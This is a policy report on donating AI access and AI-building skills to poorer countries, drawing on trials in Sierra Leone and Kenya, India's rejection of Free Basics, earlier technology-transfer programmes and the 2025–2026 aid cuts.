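
The schools received much more than access to a model, so a ministry given only free Gemini accounts could not count on the same result. Teachers had a day of training, and each school had a full-time monitor who charged the devices and dealt with technical faults. Because Gemini had a fixed place in the timetable, 69% of pupils reached the requested 12 hours of use, whereas voluntary take-up of new tools is often around 5%. The usual lessons involved no shared devices, so the trial can't separate the effect of the model from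 that of the tablets or of working in pairs. Google was testing its own product, but it hired Oxford MeasurEd to write the tests and to score them without knowing which pupils had used Gemini.

### Shopkeepers, patients and farmers

A Kenyan trial shows that advice can also do harm. In 2023, researchers recruited 640 owners of small businesses such as food stalls and car washes. Half got WhatsApp access to an AI adviser that ran on GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, and the other half got a standard business guide. According to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *How AI Helps the Best and Hurts the Rest*, 80% of the owners had never used generative AI.

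*The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance* found that a GPT-4 adviser had no clear average effect on revenue or profit. Businesses that had been doing badly before the trial did nearly 10% worse with the adviser, while those that had been doing well may have gained more than 15%. The two groups asked similar questions and got similar advice, but they chose to follow different parts of it. A 2026 model would probably give better answers than GPT-4, but owners would still have to choose which suggestions to follow. A service for struggling businesses might do better to recommend one tested step than to offer ten ideas.

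In health care, fewer documented errors do not necessarily mean healthier patients. An early study of Penda Health, a chain of Kenyan clinics, found fewer documented errors when clinicians had AI assistance, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Launches Clinician AI as Kenya Studies Show Mixed Results*. A later trial, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, randomly gave AI assistance to about half of the 103 clinical officers at 16 Kenyan clinics and measured outcomes for 9,691 patients. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the other group.

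The odds of failure were 23% lower with AI assistance after adjustment for differences between the groups, but the difference was not statistically significant. Even if the improvement was real, it would have spared only about one patient in 220. The trial found no sign that the assistance harmed anyone.

Simpler services have had some good results. In Ghana, a mathematics tutor called Rori works by text message on basic phones. The World Bank reports that two half-hour sessions a week over eight months produced nearly a year's worth of extra learning, at about $5 per pupil. In a trial across 40 Kenyan health facilities, mothers who could use a chatbot called PROMPTS learned more about health and sought care more often.

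Most figures that promoters cite measure reach rather than benefit. The World Bank's *Can AI give small scale producers the right advice?* reports that a chatbot from Digital Green, a non-profit, has reached 460,000 farmers and extension workers in five countries. The same article credits another AI farm adviser with raising profits "up to 4.7 times", but a maximum is little guide to what the typical farmer gained. *Improving smallholder agriculture with generative AI*, a randomised trial of Digital Green's chatbot in 600 Kenyan villages, runs until March 2027.

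GiveDirectly has tried a chatbot with its cash recipients in Rwanda. Between November 2025 and April 2026, 832 recipients sent it 21,169 messages, photos and menu choices, about one per person per week, according to GiveDirectly's *The robots work at night*. The charity plans to compare cash alone with cash plus a chatbot (*What 21,000 WhatsApp messages reveal about AI utility*). Comparing the chatbot with cash equal to its cost would be more useful to a donor with a fixed budget.

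### What a model needs around it

AI's usefulness also depends on what the World Bank calls "complements", which include electricity, internet connections, skills, local data and institutions that can act on a model's output. In sub-Saharan Africa, 32% of rural schools have no regular electricity and 68% have no consistent internet access. Across the region, 89% of ten-year-olds can't read and understand a simple text, which limits what a chatbot can teach them in writing.

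Many people who could benefit own a basic phone but not a smartphone. A service can reach them by voice call or text message while the model runs in a data centre. Some small models also work offline, such as Nuru, which runs on a phone and diagnosed diseased leaves more accurately than agricultural advisers did.

A donor with a small budget may achieve more by fixing a system that staff already use than by adding AI to it. In Mali, engineers made an existing app for community health workers more reliable, and this more than doubled the chance that workers completed their minimum number of home visits.

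Tools from rich countries can also fail in ways their makers did not foresee. In Nigeria, an AI tool for medical decisions recommended too many laboratory tests because its training data came from countries where doctors routinely order them. A tool for detecting diabetic eye disease rejected more than a fifth of the photographs nurses took because the lighting in their clinics differed from that in its training images. Testing a tool for a month in a few ordinary clinics would reveal such faults before a national launch.

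Governments in poorer countries told the World Bank that the main obstacles in front-line services are a lack of skills, connectivity and tools in local languages. In government offices the main obstacle is data, because many records are still on paper or in separate systems. A giver should budget with these obstacles in mind. If the farmers' advice service pays $730,000 for tokens, it may need more than that for local staff, recorded speech and training.

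### Why India rejected Free Basics

In February 2015 Facebook and an Indian mobile operator, Reliance Communications, began offering a small set of websites without data charges, a service Facebook later named Free Basics. Facebook argued that people with no internet access would get health information, job listings and news, and that many would go on to pay for the full internet.

Critics, including many Indian technology start-ups, objected that Facebook was deciding which part of the internet poor people would see. A website had to meet Facebook's technical rules to join, and its traffic passed through Facebook's servers. A new Indian company outside the service would have to compete with rivals that cost nothing to visit. Facebook opened the platform to more websites but kept control of the rules.

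The telecoms regulator held a public consultation in December 2015 and told Reliance to suspend the service. Facebook bought large advertisements and prompted its Indian users to send the regulator ready-made messages of support. The regulator complained that these messages did not answer its questions. On 8 February 2016 it barred operators from charging different prices for data based on content. It reasoned that most Indians were not yet online, so such pricing could let operators shape what the internet was for them. Facebook withdrew Free Basics from India within days.

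India lost little by refusing Free Basics, partly because of luck. Seven months later Jio entered the market with free data for the whole internet, and its rivals cut their prices. A smaller country without such a competitor might have waited much longer for affordable access. Dozens of other countries accepted Free Basics, so other governments may not decide as India did.

A free AI assistant could give one company even more influence than Free Basics, because the assistant writes the answers. If it is the only one that millions of people can afford, its maker affects what they read about medicines, loans and elections. A giver can reduce this problem by funding an allowance that people or local services can spend with any provider that meets published standards. The recipient's regulator should set those standards before the launch. Facebook's campaign also suggests that a giver shouldn't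 try to override a regulator by rallying its own customers.

Google's offer to Jio customers waives the fee for a paid plan but does not make data for Gemini cheaper than data for a rival, so it seems to avoid the pricing practice that India banned. It still favours one company's model, which a competition authority might want to examine.

### Open-weight models as an alternative

An open-weight model makes the recipient less dependent on one company. A government can run the model itself or hire one of several competing hosts, and switch hosts if the price rises. It can also keep using a version that works, whereas the provider of a hosted model may replace or retire it.

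The best open-weight models are still somewhat less capable than the best closed ones, but an adapted model can do better at a particular job. The World Bank reports that SEA-LION, a set of models for Southeast Asian languages, sometimes outperforms the largest global models in those languages. Small models adapted from larger ones can also do better on a narrow task, such as detecting hate speech in Nigerian Twitter posts.

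Most of the best open-weight models are Chinese, probably for commercial reasons. The leading American developers earn their money from hosted models and keep the weights of their strongest ones private. Chinese developers find it harder to sell hosted access abroad, because American export controls limit their supply of chips and many foreign customers don't want to send their data to China. If they publish the weights, customers can run the models on their own machines. A free release also attracts programmers who may later build on the company's paid products.

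A Chinese model running on local machines need not send any data to China, but its answers on subjects such as Taiwan tend to follow Chinese censorship. A ministry should test for this before putting such a model in schools. Other open-weight models include Mistral from France, Apertus from Switzerland and Falcon from the United Arab Emirates.

The supply of new open models may not last. According to the World Bank, their share of notable new models has declined steadily since 2020. A developer that has published its models' weights so far can keep its next model closed, and its government could restrict exports.

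Copies a recipient has already downloaded would keep working, but the recipient can't be sure of getting the next version. It should keep its own copy of any model it relies on, with the licence and the software needed to run the model.

Recipients may have a copy of an open model but be unable to use it. *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (Stinckwich, Wong and colleagues, 2026) points out that the data, computing power and expertise to run open models are often concentrated elsewhere. Some groups do have these resources. HelpMum, a Nigerian organisation, trained a version of Meta's open-weight Llama on more than 36,000 questions and answers about maternal health (Ajibade, Odunsi and colleagues, 2026, *Evaluating Fine-Tuned and Base Language Models in Maternal and Vaccination Healthcare*). Two Nigerian doctors rated its answers to 100 questions 4.9% higher than the original model's. This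 gain is modest, and the test did not measure effects on the health of mothers or babies.

### Misuse

Wider access also helps people who want to cause harm, as Dennis and colleagues warn. The provider of a hosted model can look for suspicious requests, close accounts and fix a weakness for everyone at once. If the model is open-weight, users can remove its safeguards through further training, and nobody can recall the copies. However, people may resell donated accounts for hosted models to criminals who want to hide their identity.

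A donor should consider how much its gift adds to the danger. Helping a country run a model that anyone can already download gives attackers almost nothing new. Publishing the weights of a closed model would add far more risk, and nobody could reverse it. For models with dangerous capabilities in hacking or biology, supervised access for verified institutions is safer than a free public account or a downloadable copy.

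Governments can misuse AI too. The World Bank reports that autocracies and weak democracies are more likely to import AI surveillance tools, such as facial recognition, after political unrest. Under a national licence, a ministry that administers the accounts might be able to read what teachers or patients ask. Poorer countries also have fewer organisations to catch AI-made falsehoods. In 2025, Africa had 66 active fact-checking groups for 1.5 billion people, while Europe had 139 for 750 million.

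### Terms on data and language

People confide in chatbots. GiveDirectly found that its Rwandan recipients trusted the chatbot because it was not human. In Sierra Leone, the researchers recorded and analysed all the pupils' conversations with Gemini, after parents consented and software removed identifying details. A permanent national service would collect far more conversations, and Ghana's and Zambia's objections to sharing health records would apply to them too.

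An agreement on model access should settle at least these points:

- The provider may not train models on users' questions without a separate agreement, which should state what the country gets in return.
- The provider deletes conversations after a fixed period, and neither it nor the government may link them to named people except under a court order.
- The contract names the languages the service must support, and native speakers test it in each of them before launch.
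- The giver promises a number of answers per language instead of a number of tokens, so that speakers of rarer languages don't get fewer answers.
- An independent body publishes error rates for each language and can suspend the service where they are too high.

Testing must include speech if users can't read. *Generative AI-powered voice technology in agricultural advisory services* (Babu and Ramadugo, 2026) reports that accurate speech recognition and farmers' own local terms were key to building a voice service in India. If the service misrecognizes the name of a pest, it can give a fluent answer about the wrong one, and a farmer listening by phone is unlikely to notice.

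## Transferring the ability to build and adapt AI

If a farm advice service keeps confusing two pests, someone has to collect new recordings, retrain the speech model and check that it has improved. A country where nobody can do this must wait for a foreign developer to fix it. Many governments therefore want skills as well as access to AI, and a giver can't easily take skills back. But skills are difficult to hand over, and programmes to transfer them in other industries have often delivered much less than they promised.

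### Why knowledge is harder to hand over than equipment

Much practical knowledge is tacit, meaning that people use it but can't put all of it into words. In the early 1970s the sociologist Harry Collins studied British laboratories trying to copy a new type of laser. Published papers described the design, but Collins found no laboratory that had built a working laser from written sources alone. The teams that succeeded had all been in contact with people who already had a working laser, and even those people did not always know which details mattered.

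Training an AI model involves similar knowledge. When Meta released its large language model OPT-175B in 2022, it also published its engineers' logbook. Hardware failures had forced them to restart training by hand at least 35 times in two months. A manual can list the right settings, but it takes practice to notice that a training run is going wrong and to decide whether to wait, change a setting or return to an earlier version of the model.

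*Does TRIPS Art. 66.2 Encourage Technology Transfer to LDCs?* (Moon, 2008) uses a definition of technology that covers equipment, skills, designs, and the links between the businesses that use them. In AI, the equipment is chips, and the designs are code, model weights and research papers. The links are working relationships with cloud companies, data collectors and customers. A donor that ships chips and helps a ministry download a model has supplied equipment and designs, but not the skills or the links.

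Absorptive capacity also matters because people learn new skills more easily when they already have related ones. According to IP-Watch's *Panel Policy Answers Needed to Boost Technology Transfer to LDCs* (2008), the economist Dominique Foray said at a 2008 panel that middle-income countries attract foreign companies, local workers learn from those companies, and the workers' new skills attract more investment, while low-income countries fall further behind.

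A country with experienced programmers can learn to adapt a model within months. A country with few programmers has to train more first, and a course on advanced AI methods there would mostly help people who are about to emigrate. The donor should find out what local teams can already do and pay for the next step.

### Six programmes

| Programme | Promise | Who paid | Who decided | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
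| Multilateral Fund for the ozone layer, since 1991 | The extra cost of replacing harmful chemicals | Rich countries | A committee with equal votes for rich and poor countries | Over 10,000 projects and a nearly complete phase-out |
| Article 66.2 of TRIPS, the world trade agreement on patents and other intellectual property, since 1995 | Incentives for companies to transfer technology to the least developed countries | Rich countries, with no set amount | Each rich country for itself | Little beyond existing aid |
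| UN climate technology bodies, since 2010 | Advice and help with projects | Mostly voluntary donors | Boards with members from rich and poor countries | Many small advisory projects |
| mRNA vaccine hub in South Africa, since 2021 | A production method for manufacturers in poorer countries | Mostly European governments and Canada | The WHO and the Medicines Patent Pool | A working method, but no vaccine on the market by 2025 |
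| Technical cooperation of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), since the 1950s | Training, experts and equipment for peaceful nuclear uses | Mostly voluntary contributions from members | Recipients propose projects and the agency's board approves them | Lasting successes in farming and medicine |
| China's joint-venture rule for carmakers, 1994–2022 | Market access for foreign companies that took a Chinese partner | The companies | The Chinese government | Modest gains in the partners' own cars |

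### The ozone fund

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 commits countries to stop making and using chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Poorer countries had caused little of the damage and did not want to pay for the switch. China and India joined only after rich countries agreed in 1990 to create the Multilateral Fund. According to The Hindu, India had wanted $1 billion and a binding duty to transfer technology, while Western countries offered $240 million for the first three years.

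The Fund pays "incremental costs", the extra expense that the switch causes. Suppose a refrigerator factory needs a new foam machine for $400,000, redesign and retraining for $60,000 and a licence for $50,000. The new chemicals cost an extra $30,000 a year during a two-year transition, and the machine saves a total of $40,000 in electricity over those two years. The incremental cost is $530,000. The owner pays for any expansion of the factory.

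The Ozone Secretariat's *Indicative list of categories of incremental costs* includes patents, royalties, retraining and research to adapt a technology to local conditions. With a clear list, a factory owner knows what to expect, but the list can become too rigid. UNEP, the UN's environment programme, reports a complaint in a proposal to amend the list that it had "acquired the force of law".

The Fund could pay for patents but rarely had to. *Patents and the Role of the Multilateral Fund* (Seidel and Ye, 2015) explains that poorer countries usually had ten more years than rich ones to make the switch, and many patents expired in the meantime. Companies had also not filed patents in most of these countries. *The gas game*, an article in the Indian environmental magazine Down To Earth, is less favourable. It reports that patent holders demanded prohibitive prices for the refrigerant HFC-134a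 and the Fund refused to pay. The two accounts differ on the Fund's rules, but Seidel and Ye also describe a case where the asking price was far too high.

Cuba wanted to make asthma inhalers without the old chemicals, but the first price estimates for a licence were well above what the Fund would cover. The project eventually spent its $1 million technology transfer fee on experts who worked with Cuban manufacturers to convert the inhalers. Bangladesh and Pakistan took similar approaches.

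Buying a licence could also fail. The Fund paid $50,000 per machine to license a patented way of making foam with liquid carbon dioxide. Many factories had technical problems with it and went back to methylene chloride, a toxic chemical that the project was supposed to avoid.

Poor countries have had real power over the money. The Fund's committee has seven members each from rich and poor countries and normally decides by consensus. If members can't reach consensus, a decision needs two-thirds of the votes and a majority in both groups, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *Terms of reference of the Executive Committee*. When all 14 members vote, any four from the same group can block a proposal. *The Multilateral Ozone Fund*, an early study, called this "almost revolutionary" in relations between rich and poor countries.

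By December 2025 the Fund had approved $4.38 billion for 10,363 projects in 144 countries, according to EIA, an environmental campaign group. That is about $423,000 per project. ICF International's *Evaluation of the Financial Mechanism of the Montreal Protocol* (2012) found that completed projects had slightly exceeded their targets, although they took 31 months on average instead of the planned 20. It also found that nobody systematically recorded which technologies the projects chose, so the Fund can show that factories stopped using the chemicals but not how much their engineers learned.

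Even this fund is now short of money. allAfrica's *Kigali Amendment Faces Crucial Test As Countries Negotiate Funding* (2026) reports that experts estimated poorer countries would need between $1.23 billion and $1.69 billion for 2027–2029. In November 2026 governments agreed on $695 million, of which only $360 million is new money, according to the Ozone Secretariat. The Multilateral Fund lists its previous three-year budget as $965 million.

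### A legal duty with little effect

The TRIPS agreement obliges members of the World Trade Organization to protect patents and other intellectual property. Poorer members saw technology transfer as part of what they would get in return. Article 66.2 requires developed countries to give their companies and institutions incentives to transfer technology to the least developed members, so that those members can build "a sound and viable technological base". It does not define technology transfer, set an amount, or oblige the companies to transfer anything.

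Moon examined every report that developed countries submitted on this duty from 1999 to 2007. The reports listed 292 programmes, but only 64 (22%) both targeted the least developed members and involved technology transfer, even under a broad definition. Spain reported a patent database for Latin America, where there are no least developed members. Australia listed about $300 million of aid for better governance. Only Sweden linked a programme directly to Article 66.2. In an update, *Meaningful Technology Transfer to LDCs* (2011), Moon again found little evidence of incentives beyond business as usual.

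Reporting has since grown. van Weelde, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Reflection on the implementation of Decision on Implementation of Article 66.2*, reviewed 708 programmes from 2018 to 2020 and surveyed the least developed members, who named information technology among their priorities. But reporting more programmes doesn't show that more technology was transferred. Fox (2019), in *Technology Transfer and the TRIPS Agreement*, concluded that rich countries were still not meeting their duty.

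In July 2026, 31 years after the TRIPS agreement took effect, Nepal again asked on behalf of the least developed countries for Article 66.2 to be put into practice (Ramakrishnan). The latest proposal in Geneva is a list of incentives that rich countries could choose to adopt (SUFE, *TRIPS Council considers technology transfer, digitalization and non-violation complaints*). An AI agreement with the same wording would probably produce the same kind of reports. The law of the sea originally went further by requiring technology transfer, but rich states had that clause removed before they joined.

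### Advice on climate, training in nuclear science

In 2010, governments created a Technology Mechanism under the UN climate convention, with a committee that advises on policy and a centre that answers requests from developing countries. A country might ask the centre to help it plan an electric bus network or set efficiency standards for air conditioners. Each request usually brings advice worth up to about $250,000, and the country has to find the money for the buses elsewhere. *Strengthening climate multilateralism for a new era of delivery* (Stiell, 2026) reports that the November 2026 climate summit strengthened these arrangements. However, the centre still relies largely on voluntary funding.

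The IAEA, best known for its nuclear inspections, also trains people from poorer countries to use radiation in medicine, farming and water management. In the 1990s it helped Tanzania rid Zanzibar's main island of the tsetse fly, which spreads a deadly cattle disease. Staff bred flies on the mainland, sterilised the males with radiation and released more than eight million of them. Wild females that mated with them had no offspring, and the population died out within about three years.

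Some nuclear knowledge also helps a country build weapons. In 2014 the political scientists Robert Brown and Jeffrey Kaplow found that countries which had received IAEA help with producing and processing nuclear fuel were more likely to pursue nuclear weapons. Governments that already wanted weapons may have been more likely to ask for that help, so the finding does not prove that the help caused the weapons programmes. Anyone sharing AI skills has a similar reason to be more careful with methods for finding security flaws than with speech recognition.

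### Vaccine know-how without the companies

In June 2021, when rich countries had bought most of the world's COVID-19 vaccines, the World Health Organization announced a hub in South Africa to teach manufacturers in poorer countries how to make messenger RNA (mRNA) vaccines. It asked Moderna and Pfizer-BioNTech to share their know-how, but neither did. Pfizer instead hired a South African company to bottle vaccine that arrived ready-made, so the company learned little about making the vaccine itself.

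Moderna had promised not to enforce its COVID-19 patents during the pandemic, so Afrigen, the Cape Town company at the centre of the hub, could copy Moderna's vaccine from public information. Working with scientists from Wits University in Johannesburg, Afrigen produced a laboratory version by early 2022. An approved product would also need trials, large-scale production and quality checks, which WHO officials expected to take at least a year longer without the companies' help. Demand for COVID-19 vaccines had collapsed by then. The hub has since trained partners in other countries and turned to other diseases.

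Weak demand has also hurt manufacturers that got the technology. Aspen, a large South African drug company, obtained a licence in 2022 to sell Johnson & Johnson's COVID-19 vaccine under its own brand, but received no orders in the months that followed. It is now preparing to make a monthly HIV prevention pill, but South Africa's government might buy the pill more cheaply abroad, according to allAfrica's *SA Company Prepares to Make the Monthly Anti-HIV Pill* (2026). *South Africa Urges Africa To Back Local Manufacturing Talk With Purchasing Commitments* (Cullinan, 2026) reports that the country's health minister urged African governments to back their talk of local manufacturing with commitments to buy.

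Some companies do share their technology. In October 2026 SwiftPharma, a Belgian biotechnology company, signed a binding agreement to transfer a plant-based production method to a South African research council (Medicines Patent Pool, *MPP, SwiftPharma and CSIR sign technology transfer agreement to advance STI prevention* (2026)). A small company may gain more from a new partner than it risks by creating a competitor. Moderna had much more to lose, because its whole business was based on mRNA.

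### What Chinese carmakers learned

China used access to its market to obtain foreign technology. From 1994, a foreign company that wanted to make cars there had to take a Chinese partner and could own no more than half of the joint venture. The economist Jie Bai and colleagues compared the quality of Chinese cars across many features, such as engines and brakes. They found that the Chinese partners' own brands tended to become strong in the same features as their foreign partners' cars.

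The joint ventures accounted for only about 8% of the quality improvement in the partners' own cars between 2001 and 2014. Much of the knowledge spread through workers who changed jobs and through shared parts suppliers, so companies without a foreign partner benefited too. The economist Sabrina Howell found that the ventures could discourage learning. When China tightened its fuel-economy rules in 2009, companies with foreign partners shifted their own brands towards cheaper, lower-quality cars, perhaps to avoid competing with their profitable joint ventures.

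Few countries could copy China's rule that foreign carmakers form joint ventures with local firms. Carmakers accepted it because they expected China to become an enormous market, and most low-income countries can't offer an AI company a market that large. Countries that negotiated together would have more influence, and could ask for local staff in engineering jobs instead of a share in the business.

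### What the successes had in common

The ozone fund and the Zanzibar project each had a defined technology, and everyone could tell whether a factory had stopped using a chemical or whether traps still caught flies. Article 66.2 has no such test, so almost any aid project can count as technology transfer.

Both also had their **costs covered**, including training and local adaptation as well as equipment. The climate centre pays mainly for advice, so the recipient has to cover the largest expense.

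**Local buyers** kept production going after the transfer. People kept buying refrigerators while factories changed the chemicals used in the appliances, whereas Aspen had a licence and a factory but received no orders.

Finally, projects need **trained staff who stay**, or at least stay in the country's industry, because the country usually loses the knowledge of those who move abroad. The Chinese evidence suggests that workers who leave for a local competitor still spread what they know. Wits University scientists similarly argue in *mRNA vaccine technology is key to Africa's public health independence* (2026) that Africa has to sustain its own vaccine expertise. Only 1% of the vaccines used there are currently made locally.

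Six programmes are too few to show how much each condition matters. The ozone fund also had an advantage that training alone can't provide. Its recipients had promised by treaty to stop using the chemicals, and its donors needed them to keep that promise.

### Applying this to AI

AI skills are easier to transfer in separate pieces, because each piece has its own buyers and its own test of success.

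| Skill | What the giver pays for | Likely local buyer | Test of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adapting models to local languages | A permanent team, chip time and visits from experienced engineers | A ministry or company with a service to run | The team adds another language without outside help |
| Building data sets | Recording, transcription, checking and legal advice | Developers of local services | A working service uses the data |
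| Evaluating models | Work placements and joint tests with foreign institutes | Regulators and government purchasing offices | The team finds a fault that the provider missed |
| Running data centres | The supplier's engineers during a handover period | Universities and ministries with reserved hours | Local staff restore service after a planned shutdown |

For language work, people cost more than computing power. A team of eight at $40,000 each costs $320,000 a year. If each attempt to adapt a model takes eight chips for three days, it uses 576 chip-hours and costs $2,880 at $5 per chip-hour. Fifty attempts a year cost $144,000, so salaries make up more than two-thirds of the $464,000 total. Muğurtay (2024), in *The Janus-Face of Innovation*, argues that free access keys and small grants for researchers fall short of what developing countries need. One reason may be that free access keys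 do not cover salaries.

Creating a data set can build local skills, as it did in Rwanda. With German aid money, the Rwandan company Digital Umuganda organised volunteers to record more than 2,000 hours of speech in Kinyarwanda for Mozilla's public collection. The team then used the recordings to help build a voice service that answered questions about COVID-19. Ordinary labelling work for foreign AI companies teaches much less. Muğurtay notes that Africans who label data for AI companies pay the same price as everyone else for the advanced features of the models they helped to improve.

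Evaluation may be the best place for many governments to start. A small team can test a model without training one, and the government needs the results before it buys a service. In 2025, government AI institutes from Kenya and several other countries tested models together in ten languages, including Kiswahili. Joint tests let newcomers learn what manuals leave out by watching experienced evaluators write questions and settle disagreements over answers.

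Data centre work is closest to the ozone fund's projects, because the equipment is standard and suppliers already teach people to run it. The supplier's engineers could operate the machines for the first year, share the work with local staff in the second and remain on call in the third. Keeping the local staff is harder. In the earlier example of 1,000 chips, raising the pay of all 20 staff by half would cost $500,000 a year, only about 2% of the cluster's yearly cost. Civil service pay rules often forbid such salaries, so an institute outside the ministry may be a better employer. Engineers from countries too small to keep a full team busy could work at a regional computing pool.

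### Where AI differs

The agreement should define a task, such as answering farmers' questions in Hausa within a set error rate, and let the team change the model whenever a better one appears. A factory that replaces an ozone-damaging chemical can use the substitute for years, but AI methods change within months. A project that took 31 months, the ozone fund's average, could teach skills for a model that nobody uses any more.

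A language team also needs its $464,000 every year indefinitely, whereas the ozone fund can pay for a conversion once. An endowment that spends 3% a year would have to hold about $15.5 million to support the team permanently.

AI methods are also more secret than ozone technologies were. A patent publishes an invention and usually expires after 20 years, which is how many ozone technologies became free to use. The leading AI developers protect their best methods mainly as trade secrets, which don't expire. Governments have few ways to change this. According to UNEP, the head of the UN's intellectual property agency said during the talks that led to the ozone fund that governments could do little with private companies beyond persuasion and incentives.

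However, developers of open-weight models publish many of their methods, and others often rediscover what a leading company keeps secret. A country willing to work some months behind the leaders can learn a great deal without their consent. It will still need engineers who have done the work before, but it could hire them directly, as Cuba did for its inhalers.

In *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) propose a Frontier AI Collaborative, a partnership of governments and companies that would give underserved countries access to the most advanced AI. They warn that the partnership would have to limit dangerous uses, and that weak infrastructure and skills could reduce its benefits. They also suggest that a share in the technology could persuade countries to join a safety agreement. Keeping those countries in the agreement would give rich countries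 a reason to continue paying, much as it did in the effort to protect the ozone layer.

Competition between the United States and China may give them a reason sooner. *China AI summit hears Global South needs equal access* (Chen, 2026) reports that in July 2026 Beijing was courting poorer countries with an AI package centred on training and infrastructure. A government with two offers can ask each side how many experienced engineers it will send, for how long, and what local staff will be able to do after those engineers leave.

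## Limiting dependence on the giver

Skills stay in a country after the engineers who taught them have gone home. Most other transfers can stop, and a government that worries about this may mean any of three things by dependence:

- **A budget that can't do without the transfer.** A finance ministry can test this by listing which salaries and supplies would go unpaid if the money stopped on 1 January, and how long it would take to replace.
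- **A service that the giver can switch off.** The simplest test is to switch it off for a day and see what still works.
- **Policy shaped by fear of losing either.** This is the hardest to detect, because a government may avoid offending a giver that has threatened nothing.

A country can avoid one kind of dependence on the giver and still have another. A ministry may pay nothing for an AI assistant, so its budget is safe, and still be unable to process tax returns without it.

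### Aid, taxes and unsteady budgets

In 2003 Sanjeev Gupta and three colleagues at the IMF tested whether governments collect less tax when they receive aid, using data from 107 countries between 1970 and 2000. They found that each extra dollar in grants was associated with about 28 cents less in domestic revenue, while cheap loans were associated with higher revenue, perhaps because governments have to repay them.

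Later studies cast doubt on the claim that transfers weaken taxation. Paul Clist and Oliver Morrissey found in 2011 that the negative link disappeared after the mid-1980s. In 2014, Morrissey and two other researchers used more accurate revenue figures and found no robust link. A designer need not assume that a transfer will have this effect, but should still check each year whether domestic revenue is falling as a share of GDP.

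The evidence that aid is unsteady is stronger. Homi Kharas of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, calculated in 2008 that aid to a typical recipient was about five times as volatile as its GDP. Using the prices investors put on risk, Kharas estimated that this volatility cost recipients 15% to 20% of the aid's value. On that estimate, $100 million of ordinary aid is worth the same as $80 million to $85 million of perfectly steady aid.

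### The cuts of 2025 and 2026

Aid fell by more in 2025 than in any other year on record. The OECD's *Preliminary official development assistance levels in 2025* (2026) puts the total from its main group of donors at $174.3 billion, 23.1% less than in 2024 in real terms. The United States cut its aid by 56.9% and accounted for three-quarters of the fall. Germany, France, Britain and Japan also gave less, and it was the first time all five of the largest donors had cut aid in the same year. A recipient with five donors could therefore lose money from all of them at once.

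The OECD's *ODA projections for 2026 and the near‑term* (2026) predicts a further 6.9% fall in official development assistance in 2026. The OECD's forecast for 2025, a drop of 9% to 17% according to *Financing the transition*, was too optimistic.

Foreign money pays for about 60% of health spending in Malawi, and the OECD projects that donor governments' direct health aid to the country will halve between 2024 and 2026. If all of Malawi's foreign health money fell by as much, the country would lose about 30% of its health spending. The OECD's projection assumes that most donors still divide their aid between sectors as they did in 2024. The Center for Global Development's *Cholera in Africa* mentions evidence that global health funding later returned to near its previous level, so the lasting fall may be smaller.

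*Debt relief and remittances can offset foreign aid cuts for most countries* (2026) counts 130 countries that received less aid in 2025 and suggests that most could replace the money. But remittances go to families, so a health ministry can't use them to pay nurses.

The speed of the American withdrawal caused additional damage. *The Economic Impact of the USAID Shutdown* (Nicolini and Sabatini, 2026) describes how the US government ordered a review of foreign aid on 20 January 2025 and eight days later told USAID's partners, typically by email, to stop work at once, without providing for an orderly close. Shipments of food and medicine halted at ports, and within weeks the government had cancelled about 83% of USAID's programmes.

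A court order let some HIV programmes resume on 11 February. But *Effects of Stop‐Work orders on HIV testing* reports that health ministries and their partners dismissed staff in programmes allowed to continue, because they did not know whether the money would last.

### Measured effects and projected deaths

The most detailed measurements concern PEPFAR, the American HIV programme. Honermann, Grimsrud and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of the United States Foreign Aid Freeze*, compared data from more than 31,000 clinics and other sites. The number of people on treatment fell by only 1.3% in a year, but HIV tests fell by 18%, the number of people starting preventive drugs by 33%, and the number of health workers by 24%.

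Part of this decline appears only because some clinics stopped reporting. At clinics that reported every quarter, the number of people on treatment rose by 0.3%, but tests fell by 6% and new diagnoses by 13%. Treatment figures may not show such damage for years, because they leave out people who don't know they have HIV.

Governments and other donors replaced some of the lost HIV funding. International funding fell by 18% to $7.3 billion in 2025, but total funding fell by only 6% because some countries spent more of their own money, according to The Financial Express. Countries supported by the Global Fund put over a million more people on treatment, according to *Despite Funding Cuts, Global Fund Sustains Progress Against HIV, TB And Malaria* (Cullinan, 2026).

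UNAIDS's *Global HIV response falters as reemergence looms* (2026) estimates that 570,000 people died of AIDS-related illnesses in 2025, the lowest number in more than 30 years. The cuts may still have caused deaths, since the number might have fallen further without them. New infections rose in 21 countries.

Nicolini and Sabatini found that night-time light, a common proxy for economic activity, dimmed within 10 kilometres of USAID's African project sites. Severe hunger increased in areas that had relied more on the agency's humanitarian aid, and the effect was about 14 times larger in less democratic countries.

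The Center for Global Development's *US Aid Cuts Fueled Conflict in Africa* finds about 5% more armed conflict events in places more exposed to the cuts. According to a separate study described in Defense One (2026), one reason is that people have less to lose by fighting when an abrupt end to aid damages the local economy.

The large death tolls in public debate are projections, and they depend on what the modellers assume:

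- Kenny and Sandefur (2025), in *Update on Lives Lost from USAID Cuts*, estimate 500,000 to 1 million deaths from the fall in American spending up to the end of the 2025 fiscal year.
- *Effects of reductions in US foreign assistance* projects 4.1 million extra AIDS deaths by 2030, with a range of 1.6 million to 6.6 million. It assumes that all American money stops and nobody replaces any of it, which has not happened.
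- An analysis of 93 countries projects 9.4 million extra deaths from all causes by 2030 if donors make mild cuts. Its highest estimate is 23 million, according to CIDRAP's *Global aid cuts could lead to 23 million deaths by 2030*.

The Associated Press has documented deaths in Nepal, Myanmar, Nigeria and Somalia linked to the USAID cuts, according to ABC News' *What to know about USAID* (2026). The US government insists that nobody has died because it closed the agency. The full toll may never be known, partly because many people who recorded deaths lost their jobs in the cuts.

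### When a technology company suspends a customer

A company can stop a digital service faster than a government can close an aid agency. The Indian oil company Nayara Energy owns about 8% of the country's refining capacity, according to S&P Global, and the Russian oil company Rosneft owns 49% of Nayara. The European Union sanctioned Nayara on 18 July 2025, and Microsoft then suspended its services to the company, including email. Nayara complained that it had lost access to its data although it had fully paid for its licences, according to The Week's *Microsoft suspends services to Nayara co sues firm in Delhi High Court* (2025).

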